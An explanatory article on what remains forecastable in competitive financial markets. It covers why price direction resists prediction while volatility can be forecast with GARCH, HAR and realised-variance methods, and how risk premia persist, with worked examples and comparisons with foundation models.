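# What stays forecastable in competitive markets when price direction does not

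## What it means to forecast a market

Market forecasting means predicting something about the future prices of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities or the contracts based on them. Most people think of it as predicting whether a price will rise or fall, which is where forecasters have their poorest record. Traders competing for profit buy at any sign of a coming rise, and their buying pushes the price up until the sign no longer predicts a gain. In the same markets, however, fairly simple methods forecast the size of the next move with real success. Similarly, wherever many agents compete, including AI systems that trade with each other, an observer may be able to forecast a good deal about the group while having little hope of predicting any one agent's next action.

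### Returns and forecast skill

An asset's return is the percentage change in its price over a period, including any payout. A share that starts the month at 100, pays a dividend of 1 and ends at 103 has returned 4%. The direction of a return is its sign, up or down. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, build their forecasting model on an identity that holds for every return R:

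R = sign(R) × |R|

The first factor is the direction and the second is the size. A forecaster can know a lot about one and nothing about the other.

The conditional distribution gives the probability of each possible return, given what the forecaster knows before the period begins. Its centre is the conditional mean, which is the average return to expect. Its spread is measured by the conditional variance, the expected squared distance of the return from that mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which people in finance call volatility.

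Whether a return looks random is conditional on the information used to forecast it. Challet and Galla's *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets* illustrates this with patterns that traders may or may not notice. Suppose a market gains 1% on average after one kind of news and loses 1% after another, and the two kinds arrive at random and equally often. The average return is zero, and so is the autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past. But anyone who knows which kind of news arrived can forecast the next day's average return.

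Forecast skill is how much a forecast made in advance beats a simple benchmark on data that played no part in building it. For returns the usual benchmark is the historical average, and the usual measure is the out-of-sample R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − h)²

Here r is the actual return, f is the forecast, h is the average of all returns up to the moment of the forecast, and the sums run over the test period. A forecast with the same total squared error as h scores 0, one with a total 1% smaller scores 0.01, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The score is negative when the forecast has a larger total squared error than h.

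Negative scores are common. A model with enough parameters will fit any stretch of past data, including the noise. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) notes that many published predictors of the stock market fail to beat the historical average on new data. For stock returns, the score is generally below 1%, according to *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025). The same formula works for volatility if squared returns replace returns and their long-run average is the benchmark.

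### Why a forecast of direction cancels itself

Suppose a share trades at 100 today, and every trader learns from a source they all trust that it will rise to 105 tomorrow. Nobody who holds the share will now sell it at 100. Buyers offer 101, then 103, because they still expect an overnight profit at those prices. They stop bidding higher only when the price is so close to 105 that the remaining gain doesn't justify the trouble and risk. Because traders act on the forecast, almost all of the rise happens today instead of tomorrow. Bad news works the same way through selling. A forecast that stops being true once enough people act on it is called self-cancelling.

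In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015), Paul Samuelson deduced that when prices already incorporate what traders can anticipate, the next price change is uncorrelated with past changes and has an expected value of zero or, in a slightly more general version, a constant average percentage. The more general version matters in practice because investors want a reward for bearing risk, so expected returns are seldom exactly zero. Competition alone does not guarantee either version. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, points out that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales, which are series whose expected next value is their present value.

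In real markets, traders take longer than a night to cancel a pattern, and some of it remains. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, describe forecasters who constantly search for patterns and move prices by trading on them, so that a stable pattern disappears once many investors have found it. This seems to be happening to trend-following, the practice of buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, measured how well recent trends predicted the next day's return in 24 futures markets from 1990 to 2020. (A futures contract fixes a price today for a trade at a later date.) The persistence of trends weakened over those decades, and a straight-line extrapolation of the decline reaches zero somewhere between 2010 and 2030. They attribute the decline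 to the amount of money that had flowed into the strategy. That is an interpretation, though a natural one, and the extrapolated dates depend heavily on the assumption that the decline follows a straight line.

Some predictability probably has to survive, because finding patterns costs money and traders would stop searching if they earned nothing from it. The remaining predictability is small because a larger amount would attract more traders, whose trading would reduce it.

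### What competition leaves free

Samuelson's result concerns the mean of the next return. To see how little else it restricts, write the next return as

r = μ + σz

where μ is the expected return, σ is the volatility for the coming period, and z is a random shock with mean zero and variance one that nobody can foresee. If traders know σ in advance, the expected return is still μ, whatever σ happens to be. Volatility may be 0.5% tomorrow and 5% next week. The shock z may follow the familiar bell curve, or it may be lopsided, or produce extreme values far more often than the bell curve would. All of these are compatible with a direction that no one can call. Nor does a forecast of σ set off the rush of orders that destroys a forecast of direction, since knowing that a large move is coming does not tell a trader whether to buy or to sell.

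A coin game has the same structure. Two players bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin, and before each toss a referee announces the stake, which is £1 or £10 with equal probability. Both players then know exactly how much the winner will gain, but neither has an edge, because each still wins half the time and has an expected gain of zero. Before the announcement, a player faces four equally likely results (−10, −1, +1 and +10) with a variance of 50.5. Afterwards only two remain, and the variance is either 1 or 100. By the formula above, the best forecast of who wins has an R-squared of zero, while a forecast of the squared result has an R-squared of 1.

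If the referee keeps the same stake for a run of tosses before changing it, wins and losses stay uncorrelated from one toss to the next, but large results tend to follow large results and small ones follow small. Economists call this volatility clustering, and it is clearly visible in prices. The textbook chapter *Temporal Structure* plots daily returns on the S&P 500 share index and on Bitcoin. In both series, the returns have too little autocorrelation to exploit, but their sizes, ignoring sign, have enough. The autocorrelation in sizes is stronger for the S&P 500.

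Real markets differ from the game in two ways. There is no referee, so forecasters have to estimate the stake from past moves with volatility models. The coin is also slightly biased, because the average return on shares is above zero, so a forecast of the size of moves also helps forecast their direction. If a month's expected return is 0.5% and shocks are normally distributed, the chance of a gain is about 55% when volatility is 4%. It falls to about 52.5% when volatility is 8%, because the same expected return is smaller relative to the noise. At these values, the effect on the chance of a gain is only a few percentage points. Brou and Luger, who credit the idea to work by Christoffersen and Diebold in 2006, use it to improve monthly forecasts of the US stock market.

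### Both kinds of skill in the same markets

Two papers by Safari and Schmidhuber allow a fairly direct comparison of how well returns and variance can be forecast in practice. Their 2025 paper on trends gives the score for returns. *Volatility Forecasts with Market Trends* (2026) forecasts the variance of the same 24 markets, which span share indices, interest rates, currencies and commodities.

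| What they forecast | Years | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day return, from recent trends | 1990–2020 | 0.01% to 0.04% |
| Next-day variance, from recent variance | 1991–2026 | 10.7% |
| Next-day variance, from recent variance and trends | 1991–2026 | 12.6% |
| Variance over the next one to two weeks, with and without trends | 1991–2026 | 23% to 28% |

The score for next-day variance is roughly 300 times the better score for next-day returns. If forecasts and returns both followed the bell curve, that better score would mean correctly predicting whether the return would be above or below average on about 50.6% of days.

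The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ by several years and both papers used cross-validation. This method fits the model on most of the sample and tests it on the rest, so some training data came from after the test period. For variance, the researchers report that training only on earlier data changes the results little.

Scores of 11% or 13% are modest in large part because variance cannot be observed directly, and the squared return of a single day is a very noisy stand-in for it. If shocks are normally distributed and the mean return is negligible, even a forecaster who knew the variance σ² exactly would score (k − 1)/(3k − 1), where k is the average of σ⁴ divided by the square of the average of σ². That score is below one third for any k. When Safari and Schmidhuber replaced the squared return with a less noisy measure, the squared distance between the day's highest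 and lowest price, scores rose to about 20% across all markets and close to 50% for share indices.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested both targets on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. The study used five time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of data series from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Upadhyay ran each model on four versions of the price data, at four horizons from five minutes to two hours, in both markets. None of the 160 combinations beat a forecast of no price change.

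One of the foundation models beat HAR, a standard method that combines averages of past volatility over different spans, at forecasting volatility over the next 5 minutes. A weighted average of past squared returns beat HAR by more, with a loss 4.5% lower than HAR's on the Nasdaq contract and 3.2% lower on the S&P contract. Volatility was therefore forecastable at this horizon, but the foundation model did not improve on the simpler average. At 30 minutes and beyond, none of the foundation models beat HAR.

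Upadhyay's results also show how easily the wrong measure can make a forecast look better than it is. The models' predicted price levels had a correlation above 0.9996 with the actual ones, but the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation. Both correlations are high because today's price makes up nearly all of tomorrow's, and every forecast contains it.

The failure on returns does not prove that returns are unpredictable. When Upadhyay planted an artificial pattern in the data, even a forecaster that knew the pattern rarely passed the test unless each one-minute move repeated the previous direction at least 60% of the time, so the test could have missed smaller edges. Other tests of direction give similar but slightly mixed results. In *The Bounce Has No Direction*, Portnaya (2026) counted how often SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, moved in the same direction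 on two different days. For consecutive days, the count was consistent with chance (p = 0.11). For days three apart, there was some sign of reversal (p = 0.02), but the evidence is weak because it comes from one gap among several in a single preprint.

### One agent, its probabilities and the crowd

Prices result from the actions of many traders. A forecaster can try to predict a particular trader's next action, the probability that the trader will take each possible action, or an aggregate across all the traders, such as a total, an average or a frequency.

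Challet and Galla's model lets us work out all three. In each round, every trader buys or sells one unit after looking at the same score, a running tally of how far buying has outweighed selling. Trend-followers are more likely to buy when the score is positive and to sell when it is negative. A second group, which the paper calls fundamentalists, does the opposite. Suppose there are 10,000 traders, a quarter of them fundamentalists, and the score is such that each trend-follower buys with probability 60% and each fundamentalist with probability 40%. A forecaster who knows these probabilities will still be wrong about any one trader 40% of the time, but the number of buyers will be 5,500, give or take about 49.

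The total is easy to forecast because the individual surprises are independent and mostly cancel. As the number of traders grows, the error in forecasting their average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, while the error in forecasting any one trader stays the same. A market in which 5,500 traders always buy and 4,500 always sell would produce the same total, so successful forecasts of the total can't be used to distinguish the two markets, even though anyone who knew which trader was which could predict every action in the second one.

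Forecasting a market from the behaviour of individual traders requires knowing how closely their choices are related. If 10,000 traders each buy with probability 55% but all follow the same toss, the number of buyers is either 10,000 or zero. Similarly, Pesaran argues in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that prices can be efficient even if individual investors are irrational, as long as their errors are only weakly related, a condition that may fail in times of euphoria or gloom.

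Price direction is also an aggregate, since the return in this model is proportional to buyers minus sellers, so large numbers alone do not make an aggregate forecastable. Challet and Galla show that when fundamentalists are the majority and nobody reacts too sharply to the score, any lean in the market leads to trades against it. The score settles near zero, and each trader buys or sells with nearly equal probability. The expected imbalance is then zero and its sign is unpredictable, but its typical size can still be forecast. With mild reactions, 10,000 traders behave like nearly independent fair coin tosses, and the surplus of buyers or sellers has a standard deviation close to 100.

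## Forecasting the size of price moves

Volatility is forecastable mainly because large price moves cluster. Mandelbrot (1963) wrote in *The variation of certain speculative prices*, which drew heavily on cotton prices, that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes – of either sign". This observation qualifies the paper's main model, which treats successive price changes as independent draws from a distribution with infinite variance. Mandelbrot credited the economist Hendrik Houthakker with stressing this pattern in daily cotton prices.

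In *Predictably Unpredictable*, a fund manager's research note, Bethke and Tricker (2022) measured the clustering across a range of futures markets. At a gap of five days, the autocorrelation was 0 for returns and 0.18 for squared returns. According to Cont, the autocorrelation of absolute returns, which ignore the sign, also stays positive at gaps from a few minutes to several weeks, while that of returns is often negligible beyond about 20 minutes. If returns were independent draws from a single distribution, all of these autocorrelations would be zero. Some economists trace clustering to the way traders react to each other, but a forecaster can use the clustering without knowing its cause.

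### From ARCH to GARCH

Almost twenty years after Mandelbrot's paper, Robert Engle turned clustering into a forecasting method. His ARCH model of 1982 (the letters stand for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, meaning a variance that changes over time and depends on past values) starts from the equation in the previous section. At a daily horizon the expected return is tiny compared with the volatility, so the model can leave it out:

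r_t = σ_t z_t

The forecast of tomorrow's variance is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the last q squared returns:

σ²_{t+1} = ω + α₁r²_t + α₂r²_{t−1} + … + α_q r²_{t−q+1}

A large return on any of those days raises the forecast. Because clusters last for weeks, however, the model needs a long list of past returns, and the forecaster has to estimate a weight for each one. Tim Bollerslev's generalised version of 1986, GARCH, replaces most of the list with the previous forecast. The most common form, GARCH(1,1), uses one squared return and one past variance:

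σ²_{t+1} = ω + αr²_t + βσ²_t

The previous forecast already depends on the returns before it. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives the latest squared return a weight of α, the one before it αβ, the one before that αβ², and so on. The equation's three parameters therefore replace the many that a very long ARCH model would need.

Take returns in percent, and let ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90. The long-run average variance is ω/(1 − α − β) = 0.02/0.02 = 1, so volatility on a normal day is 1%. Now suppose that the price moves by 4% on a day when the forecast variance was 1. The forecast for the next day is

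0.02 + 0.08 × 4² + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20

and its square root gives a volatility of about 1.48%. If the shocks followed the bell curve, the chance of a move larger than 3% would rise from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 23.

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster replaces the squared returns that aren't yet known with their expected values. Each additional day multiplies the forecast's excess over the long-run variance by α + β = 0.98. The excess starts at 1.20 and halves in about 34 trading days.

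| Trading days after the first forecast day | Forecast variance | Forecast volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.48% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.41% |
| 34 | 1.60 | 1.27% |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.08% |

All four forecasts date from the evening of the 4% move, and the next day's return will change them. If the price does not move, forecast volatility drops from 1.48% to 1.41%. A second 4% move raises it to 1.81%.

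These figures would be the same whether the price rose or fell by 4%, because the formula squares the return. This is a simplification for shares, whose volatility tends to rise more after falls than after gains. Economists call this tendency the leverage effect, and several later models weight falls separately.

The parameters in the example are close to estimates from real data. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) fitted GARCH(1,1) to daily exchange rates from 1987 to 1992. For the Deutschmark against the dollar they estimated ω = 0.022, α = 0.068 and β = 0.898, and for the yen 0.026, 0.104 and 0.844. With these values, excess variance halves in about 20 trading days for the mark and 13 for the yen.

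### Why good forecasts once looked poor

During the 1990s, GARCH models fitted past data well, but their forecasts seemed to explain almost nothing. When Andersen and Bollerslev forecast the variance of the mark and yen exchange rates over the following year, the forecasts accounted for 4.7% of the variation in the mark's daily squared returns and 2.6% in the yen's. Similar results for shares and bonds had led some economists to doubt that the models were useful in practice.

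The low scores came largely from the yardstick, because the squared return of a single day is, as the previous section noted, a very noisy measure of variance. With bell-curve shocks, it is less than a tenth of the true variance on a quarter of days and more than 2.7 times the true variance on a tenth of them. Andersen and Bollerslev worked out the highest R-squared that a correct GARCH(1,1) model can reach against squared returns:

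R² = α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ)

The ceiling is 6.4% for the mark and 9.6% for the yen, compared with about 14% in the worked example above. The mark forecasts were quite close to the best possible score, but the yen forecasts were well below theirs.

Prices from within the day provide a much better yardstick. Suppose that a price rises 2% in the morning and falls 2% in the afternoon. The daily return is about zero, and so is its square, though the day was anything but quiet. Adding the squared returns of the two halves gives 4 + 4 = 8, or a volatility of about 2.8%. With M short intervals in the day, the general formula is

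RV_t = r²_{t,1} + r²_{t,2} + … + r²_{t,M}

Realised variance (RV) is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals within a day, and its square root is the realised volatility. As the intervals shrink, the noise in the individual squared returns averages out and the sum approaches the price's actual variance that day.

Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a market with the Deutsche mark's parameters and compared the same daily forecasts with several measures of volatility. The R-squared was 6.3% against squared daily returns, 38.3% against the sum of squared hourly returns and 48.3% against the sum of squared five-minute returns. It would have been 49.5% if they could have observed the variance exactly. The forecasts also explained about half of the variation in the volatility of real exchange rates when the researchers measured volatility from intraday data.

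Recording prices more often during the day does not improve an estimate of the expected return, because a day's return depends only on the first and last price. A forecaster can learn a lot about volatility from one day of trading, but needs decades of data to estimate the average return on shares with any precision.

Realised variance overstates volatility when it is measured over very short intervals, because prices move back and forth between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Researchers commonly use five-minute intervals as a compromise between reducing this error and keeping enough data. For shares, the measure also leaves out price changes between the close and the next opening, which may include the largest move of the day.

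### HAR

Once volatility can be measured day by day, forecasting it becomes an ordinary regression. The standard one is Fulvio Corsi's HAR model of 2009, short for heterogeneous autoregressive. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, writes it as

forecast of σ_{t+1} = β₀ + β₁σ_t + β₂σ_week + β₃σ_month

where σ_t is today's realised volatility and the other two terms are its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days. Corsi's reasoning was that markets contain traders who act on daily, weekly and monthly horizons.

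The three averages overlap, so the weights on past days fall in steps as the days get older. If β₁ = 0.4, β₂ = 0.3 and β₃ = 0.2, today's volatility has a weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it has 0.07, and each of the remaining 17 has 0.01. These steps roughly reproduce long memory, in which the autocorrelation of volatility falls quickly at first and then very slowly. In GARCH(1,1), it falls by the same proportion every day. For the 40 US shares in Brini's data, the average autocorrelation of realised variance was 0.60 from one day to the next and still 0.10 after 22 days.

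A few extreme days can dominate such calculations. The realised variance of gold futures in the same data had no measurable autocorrelation, even at one day. Its excess kurtosis, which measures how far extreme values dominate a series, was 3,968 in a sample of 4,206 days. That is close to the maximum possible for a sample of this length, so a single day must account for nearly all of the variation. Taking logarithms shrinks such values, and Log-HAR, which applies the same regression to the logarithm of volatility, is now a common benchmark.

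### HAR against newer methods

Corsi's HAR regression has only four coefficients, and many researchers have tried to beat it with larger models. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) reports that random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks both outperformed a broad set of HAR models, with larger gains at longer horizons. These methods had many predictors besides past volatility, and HAR struggled to use so many.

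The evidence is less favourable for pretrained time-series models. In *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025) tested Google's TimesFM on 21 national share indices from 2000 to 2021. Without further training, it was a reasonable baseline. After they trained it on each index's own volatility and updated it three times as new data came in, it beat HAR and the other standard models in formal tests. However, HAR may have been at a disadvantage because they re-estimated it just as rarely, even though refitting it daily takes almost no computation.

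Brini did re-estimate the standard models daily, using the last 1,000 days each time. The study covers 50 shares, currencies and futures, and compares eight standard models with nine foundation models that had no training on the series they forecast. It scores them with a loss function called QLIKE, where F is the forecast variance:

QLIKE = RV/F − ln(RV/F) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect forecast and larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high. Predicting half the realised variance gives a loss of 0.31, and predicting double gives 0.19. The table shows each model's loss relative to Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets, so a value below 1 is better than Log-HAR.

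| Model | One day ahead | One week ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the nine models with under a million parameters, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and by less than 2%. This lead came mostly from the average level of its forecasts. All the models predicted too low a variance on average, and when Brini corrected each one for this, the lead disappeared at one day and one week but remained at one month.

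These results fit Upadhyay's minute-by-minute tests in the previous section, where a weighted average of past squared returns did better than any foundation model. They are also consistent with the gains from machine learning, which came from models that trained on market data and used additional predictors. The patterns a general-purpose model learns from weather, retail sales and electricity demand seem to add little to the information in three averages of past volatility.

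Forecast accuracy depends far more on the horizon than on the choice among the leading models. In regressions of realised volatility on the Log-HAR forecast, the average R-squared was 52% for the next day, 29% for the day one week ahead and 6% for the day one month ahead. For Tiny Time Mixers, the figures were 52%, 30% and 8%. These figures slightly overstate accuracy because the regression corrects for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, while the out-of-sample R-squared penalises them. They are also for single days, and the average over a whole week or month is easier to forecast because the surprises of individual days partly cancel.

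### Why acting on the forecast does not cancel it

Trading on a forecast of direction moves the price being forecast, but trading on a volatility forecast mostly moves something other than volatility. Many traders use volatility forecasts to trade options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on or before a later date. The owner gains from a large move in one direction and can lose no more than the option's cost if the price moves the other way, so an option is worth more when large moves are likely.

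Consider an option to buy a share for 100 in 21 trading days, when the share now trades at 100. With bell-curve shocks and an interest rate of zero, the option is worth roughly

0.4 × 100 × √(total variance over the 21 days)

At the normal volatility of 1% a day this comes to about 1.83. After the 4% move in the GARCH example, the forecast variance averages 1.99 a day over the next 21 days, and the value rises to about 2.58. Traders who know the forecast will buy the option for anything less, and competition among them soon raises the price to 2.58. At that price, traders can no longer profit from the forecast, but it is still correct, because the higher option price does not make the share's next moves smaller. In practice options tend to cost somewhat more than the forecast alone implies, because their sellers want a reward for bearing risk.

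Competition therefore removes the easy profit from forecasts of both direction and volatility. The profit from a direction forecast disappears only when the forecast is no longer true, whereas the profit from a volatility forecast disappears once option prices match it, whatever level of volatility it predicts.

The long record of these models supports this argument. GARCH has been public since 1986 and HAR since 2009, and banks and funds use both every day. Yet the forecasts in Brini's study, which runs to January 2026, explained half of the next day's variation. Trend-following, by contrast, lost much of its power as money flowed into it, as the previous section described.

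Volatility forecasts can still affect the price moves they predict. Investors who expect more volatility may want a higher return for holding shares, which would make the share price fall at once. Traders who act on a forecast by trading options or changing the size of their positions can also affect later price moves.

Options trading affects share prices through hedging. Dealers who sell options usually don't want to bet on the share's direction, so they hold shares to offset the option's gains and losses. They have to buy more shares as the price rises and sell as it falls, which pushes the price further in the same direction. Dealers who have bought options need to make the opposite trades, which dampen price moves.

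Let n be the move that news alone would cause, and suppose that for every 1% move, hedging orders push the price by a further f%. The total move m satisfies m = n + fm, so

m = n/(1 − f)

If f = 0.1, news worth 1% moves the price by 1.11%. If dealers have mostly bought options and f = −0.1, the same news moves it by only 0.91%. These values are illustrative. The real size of f depends on how many options are outstanding, how easily the market absorbs orders and, above all, who hedges. Every option has a buyer and a seller, so if both hedged in full, their orders would roughly cancel.

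The formula also shows that hedging can become dangerous, because the total move grows without limit as f approaches 1. In October 1987 many US institutions followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which imitates a protective option by selling share index futures as the market falls. Accounts of the crash on 19 October, when the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth, commonly partly blame their selling.

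Funds that aim for constant volatility create a different kind of feedback, because they set their positions in proportion to target volatility divided by forecast volatility. If a 4% price move in either direction raises the forecast from 1% to 1.48%, such a fund has to sell about a third of its holding. If many funds sell together, they push the price down and make the next move larger, so their forecast of high volatility is partly self-fulfilling. Slower trading weakens the effect. A fund that moves 15% of the way to its new target each day sells only about 5% of its holding on the first day.

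Anyone who knows the funds' rule can also predict their selling and sell first. The fall then comes earlier, perhaps on the day of the original shock, and adds to that day's move. Trading on the forecast thus removes the predictable later fall, but the extra volatility remains.

Trading on volatility can change volatility, as it does in hedging and volatility targeting. But neither practice gives traders a reason to keep trading until the volatility forecast is useless. A forecaster who knows the positions of dealers and funds could include the effect of their trading in the model.

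### Whether the forecasts earn money

An investor can try to profit from a volatility forecast by trading options whose prices imply a different volatility. In *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, Pollok (2025) forecast the daily variance of S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2019. Machine-learning and factor models rarely beat the benchmarks clearly on the usual measures of error, but small improvements in the forecasts led to economically significant gains in the returns of hypothetical option portfolios. Profits from such portfolios are hard to interpret because part of them may be a reward for bearing volatility risk.

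Investors can also use the forecast to decide how much of an asset to hold. In *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2017), Moreira and Muir scaled positions in the US stock market and several well-known investment strategies by the inverse of the previous month's realised variance. The scaled portfolios had higher average returns relative to their volatility than the originals. Whether scaling helps depends on how the expected return changes when volatility rises.

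Suppose a market spends half its time with a volatility of 10% a year and half with 20%, and its expected return above the interest rate is 6% a year in both states. An investor who always holds one unit earns that 6% with an overall volatility of 15.8%, a return-to-volatility ratio of 0.38. Another investor holds 1.6 units in the calm state and 0.4 in the volatile one, in inverse proportion to the variance. This investor also averages 6%, but with a volatility of 12.6%, which raises the ratio to 0.47.

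If the expected return instead rises in line with the variance, to 2.4% in the calm state and 9.6% in the rough one, the first investor's ratio stays at 0.38. The second investor now holds the most when the expected return is lowest, and gets a ratio of only 0.30. Moreira and Muir's result therefore implies that expected returns do not rise enough in volatile months to compensate for the extra risk.

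Later papers cast doubt on how much of the gain an investor could have collected. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues examined 103 equity strategies in *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2020) and found that the managed versions did not systematically beat the originals. Much of the apparent gain came from combining a managed portfolio with its original in proportions that an investor could have known only afterwards. When the researchers estimated the proportions from earlier data alone, the combinations generally did worse than the original portfolios.

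Barroso and Detzel, in *Do Limits to Arbitrage Explain the Benefits of Volatility-Managed Portfolios?* (2021), found that trading costs eliminated the gains for most strategies. The main exception was the market as a whole. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal, in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2024), adjusted several strategies together so that some of the trades offset each other, and found a gain on new data after costs. The case for extra returns is therefore unsettled and depends heavily on costs and on how the investor combines the portfolios.

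A more dependable use of volatility forecasts is keeping risk steady. Brini calculated what this is worth to an investor who wants a volatility of 20% a year and whose expected return rises in proportion to volatility. Before costs, a perfect forecast was worth 4% of wealth a year, and Log-HAR was worth 3.54%. Tiny Time Mixers added about 0.02 percentage points. These figures measure the investor's satisfaction as a share of wealth, after a deduction for risk, rather than trading profit.

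Trading costs can make a more accurate forecast worth less than a less accurate one. When Brini charged the investor the usual gap between buying and selling prices on every trade, the value of Log-HAR fell to 2.57% and that of the perfect forecast to 1.62%. The perfect forecast follows every jump in daily volatility, so an investor using it would have traded about 73 times their wealth each year.

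### Jumps, crises and changes of regime

Models that learn from past price moves do not predict the first large move in a cluster. In the GARCH example, the forecast volatility was 1% on the day of the 4% move. If daily moves followed a bell curve, a move at least four times the volatility would occur on about one day in 16,000, or once in about 60 years of trading. Such moves are much more common in real markets.

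Some price jumps happen on known dates, because companies and central banks announce in advance when they will publish results or decisions. A forecaster can predict larger price moves for those days. Other jumps come without notice and leave little time to react. Mandelbrot pointed out that a trader who planned to sell at a certain price during a fall may find that the price jumped past that level with hardly any trades there.

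Underestimating volatility does more harm than overestimating it. In Brini's calculation, an investor whose forecast is twice the realised volatility still gets three quarters of the value of a perfect forecast, while an investor whose forecast is half the realised volatility gets none of it.

A jump can also leave the forecast too high afterwards. If the price adjusts to a piece of news in one step and then settles, GARCH will go on predicting high volatility for weeks. Some versions of HAR try to separate jumps from ordinary variation with a measure called bipower variation, which multiplies each intraday absolute return by the one before it instead of squaring it:

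BPV_t = (π/2) × (|r_{t,2}||r_{t,1}| + |r_{t,3}||r_{t,2}| + … + |r_{t,M}||r_{t,M−1}|)

If three successive returns are 0.1%, 3% and 0.1%, their squares add up to 9.02, almost all of it from the jump. Bipower variation gives only 0.94, because each product pairs the jump with a small neighbouring return. Separating out jumps made little difference in Brini's tests, where a HAR model with a separate jump term came within 3% of an ordinary HAR fitted in the same way.

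Forecast errors grow quickly at the start of a crisis. Log-HAR's average squared error at least doubled at every horizon after March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets. Part of the increase arose because the same percentage error is larger in absolute terms when volatility is high. Some models also became less accurate relative to others. HAR versions with extra terms for jumps, falls and measurement error had the lowest QLIKE losses in the calmer markets before March 2020, but were among the least accurate at one day and one week afterwards.

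GARCH also assumes that volatility returns to a fixed average, but that average sometimes changes. Suppose that in the worked example the true long-run variance doubles from 1 to 2 and the forecaster keeps the old parameters. Recent squared returns raise the next-day forecast to 1.8 on average, only 10% too low. But the forecast for a day six months ahead falls almost to the old average, at about 1.06, little more than half the true value.

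Re-estimating the model on recent data corrects the error only gradually. With a window of 1,000 trading days, the new regime takes two years to make up half of the sample. A shorter window adapts sooner, but contains fewer large moves, and its estimates are less precise.

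## Forecasting the reward for bearing risk

Volatility models can ignore the expected return from one day to the next, but over decades it dominates. Shares have returned much more than the interest rate on average, and competition has not eliminated the difference even though every professional investor knows about it. Economists call this difference a risk premium, the extra average return that investors receive for holding an asset that does badly when losses hurt most. Forecasters can be fairly confident that the premium on shares will be positive over long periods, but it is much less clear whether they can predict how it changes from month to month.

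### Why competition leaves a premium

Suppose the economy next year is equally likely to be in a good state or a bad one, and the interest rate is zero. In the bad state people lose jobs and businesses fail, so an extra unit of money is worth more to almost everyone. Traders will therefore pay 0.6 today for a contract that delivers 1 in the bad state, but only 0.4 for a contract that delivers 1 in the good state. Buying both contracts costs 1 and delivers 1 for certain, as a zero interest rate requires.

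Now take a share that pays 150 in the good state and 50 in the bad one. A trader can assemble the same payoffs from the two contracts, so the share must cost

0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90

Its expected payoff is 100 and its price is 90, so its expected return is about 11%. Even if every trader knows this, nobody bids the price up to 100, because the buyer also has to accept a loss of 40 in the state where money is scarcest. The 11% compensates the buyer for that risk. The traders in the first section who knew that a share would rise from 100 to 105 overnight faced no such risk, so they kept buying until the gain was gone.

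The premium depends on when an asset loses money. Each of the three assets below pays 150 or 50 with equal odds, for an expected payoff of 100.

| What decides the payoff | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 150 in the good state, 50 in the bad | 90 | 11.1% |
| A coin toss unrelated to the economy | 100 | 0% |
| 50 in the good state, 150 in the bad | 110 | −9.1% |

The coin-toss asset earns no premium because investors can spread their money over many such assets and the tosses cancel out. The last asset works as insurance, so its buyers accept an average loss.

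To state this generally, divide the price of each contract by the probability of its state. This gives a weight m of 0.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one. An asset's price is the average of m times its payoff. If R is the payoff divided by the price, and R_f is the same ratio for a riskless loan, it follows that

E[R] − R_f = −R_f × cov(m, R)

For the share, the covariance is −0.111 and R_f is 1, so the premium is again 11.1%. Nobody can observe m in real markets, so economists need a theory of what makes money scarce. In the classical theory, which *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026) credits to Breeden (1979), the premium depends on how closely an asset's return moves with growth in total consumption.

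Competition can still shrink a premium by spreading the bad-state loss over more people. If new investors took on some of that loss, and the contract prices moved to 0.45 and 0.55, the share would cost 95 and return 5.3%. The premium would disappear only if money were worth the same in both states, and trading cannot achieve that while a recession makes the whole economy poorer.

### The premium over long periods

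Between 1953 and 2021, US shares returned on average 1.8% a quarter more than the interest rate, or about 7% a year. *Sources of Return Predictability* (Gafka, Savor and Wilson, 2023) reports this premium and splits it by type of day. Days with scheduled news about inflation, unemployment or interest rates contributed 0.6 percentage points, and all other days contributed 1.2. There are only about 30 announcement days a year, so a third of the premium came from at most about an eighth of trading days.

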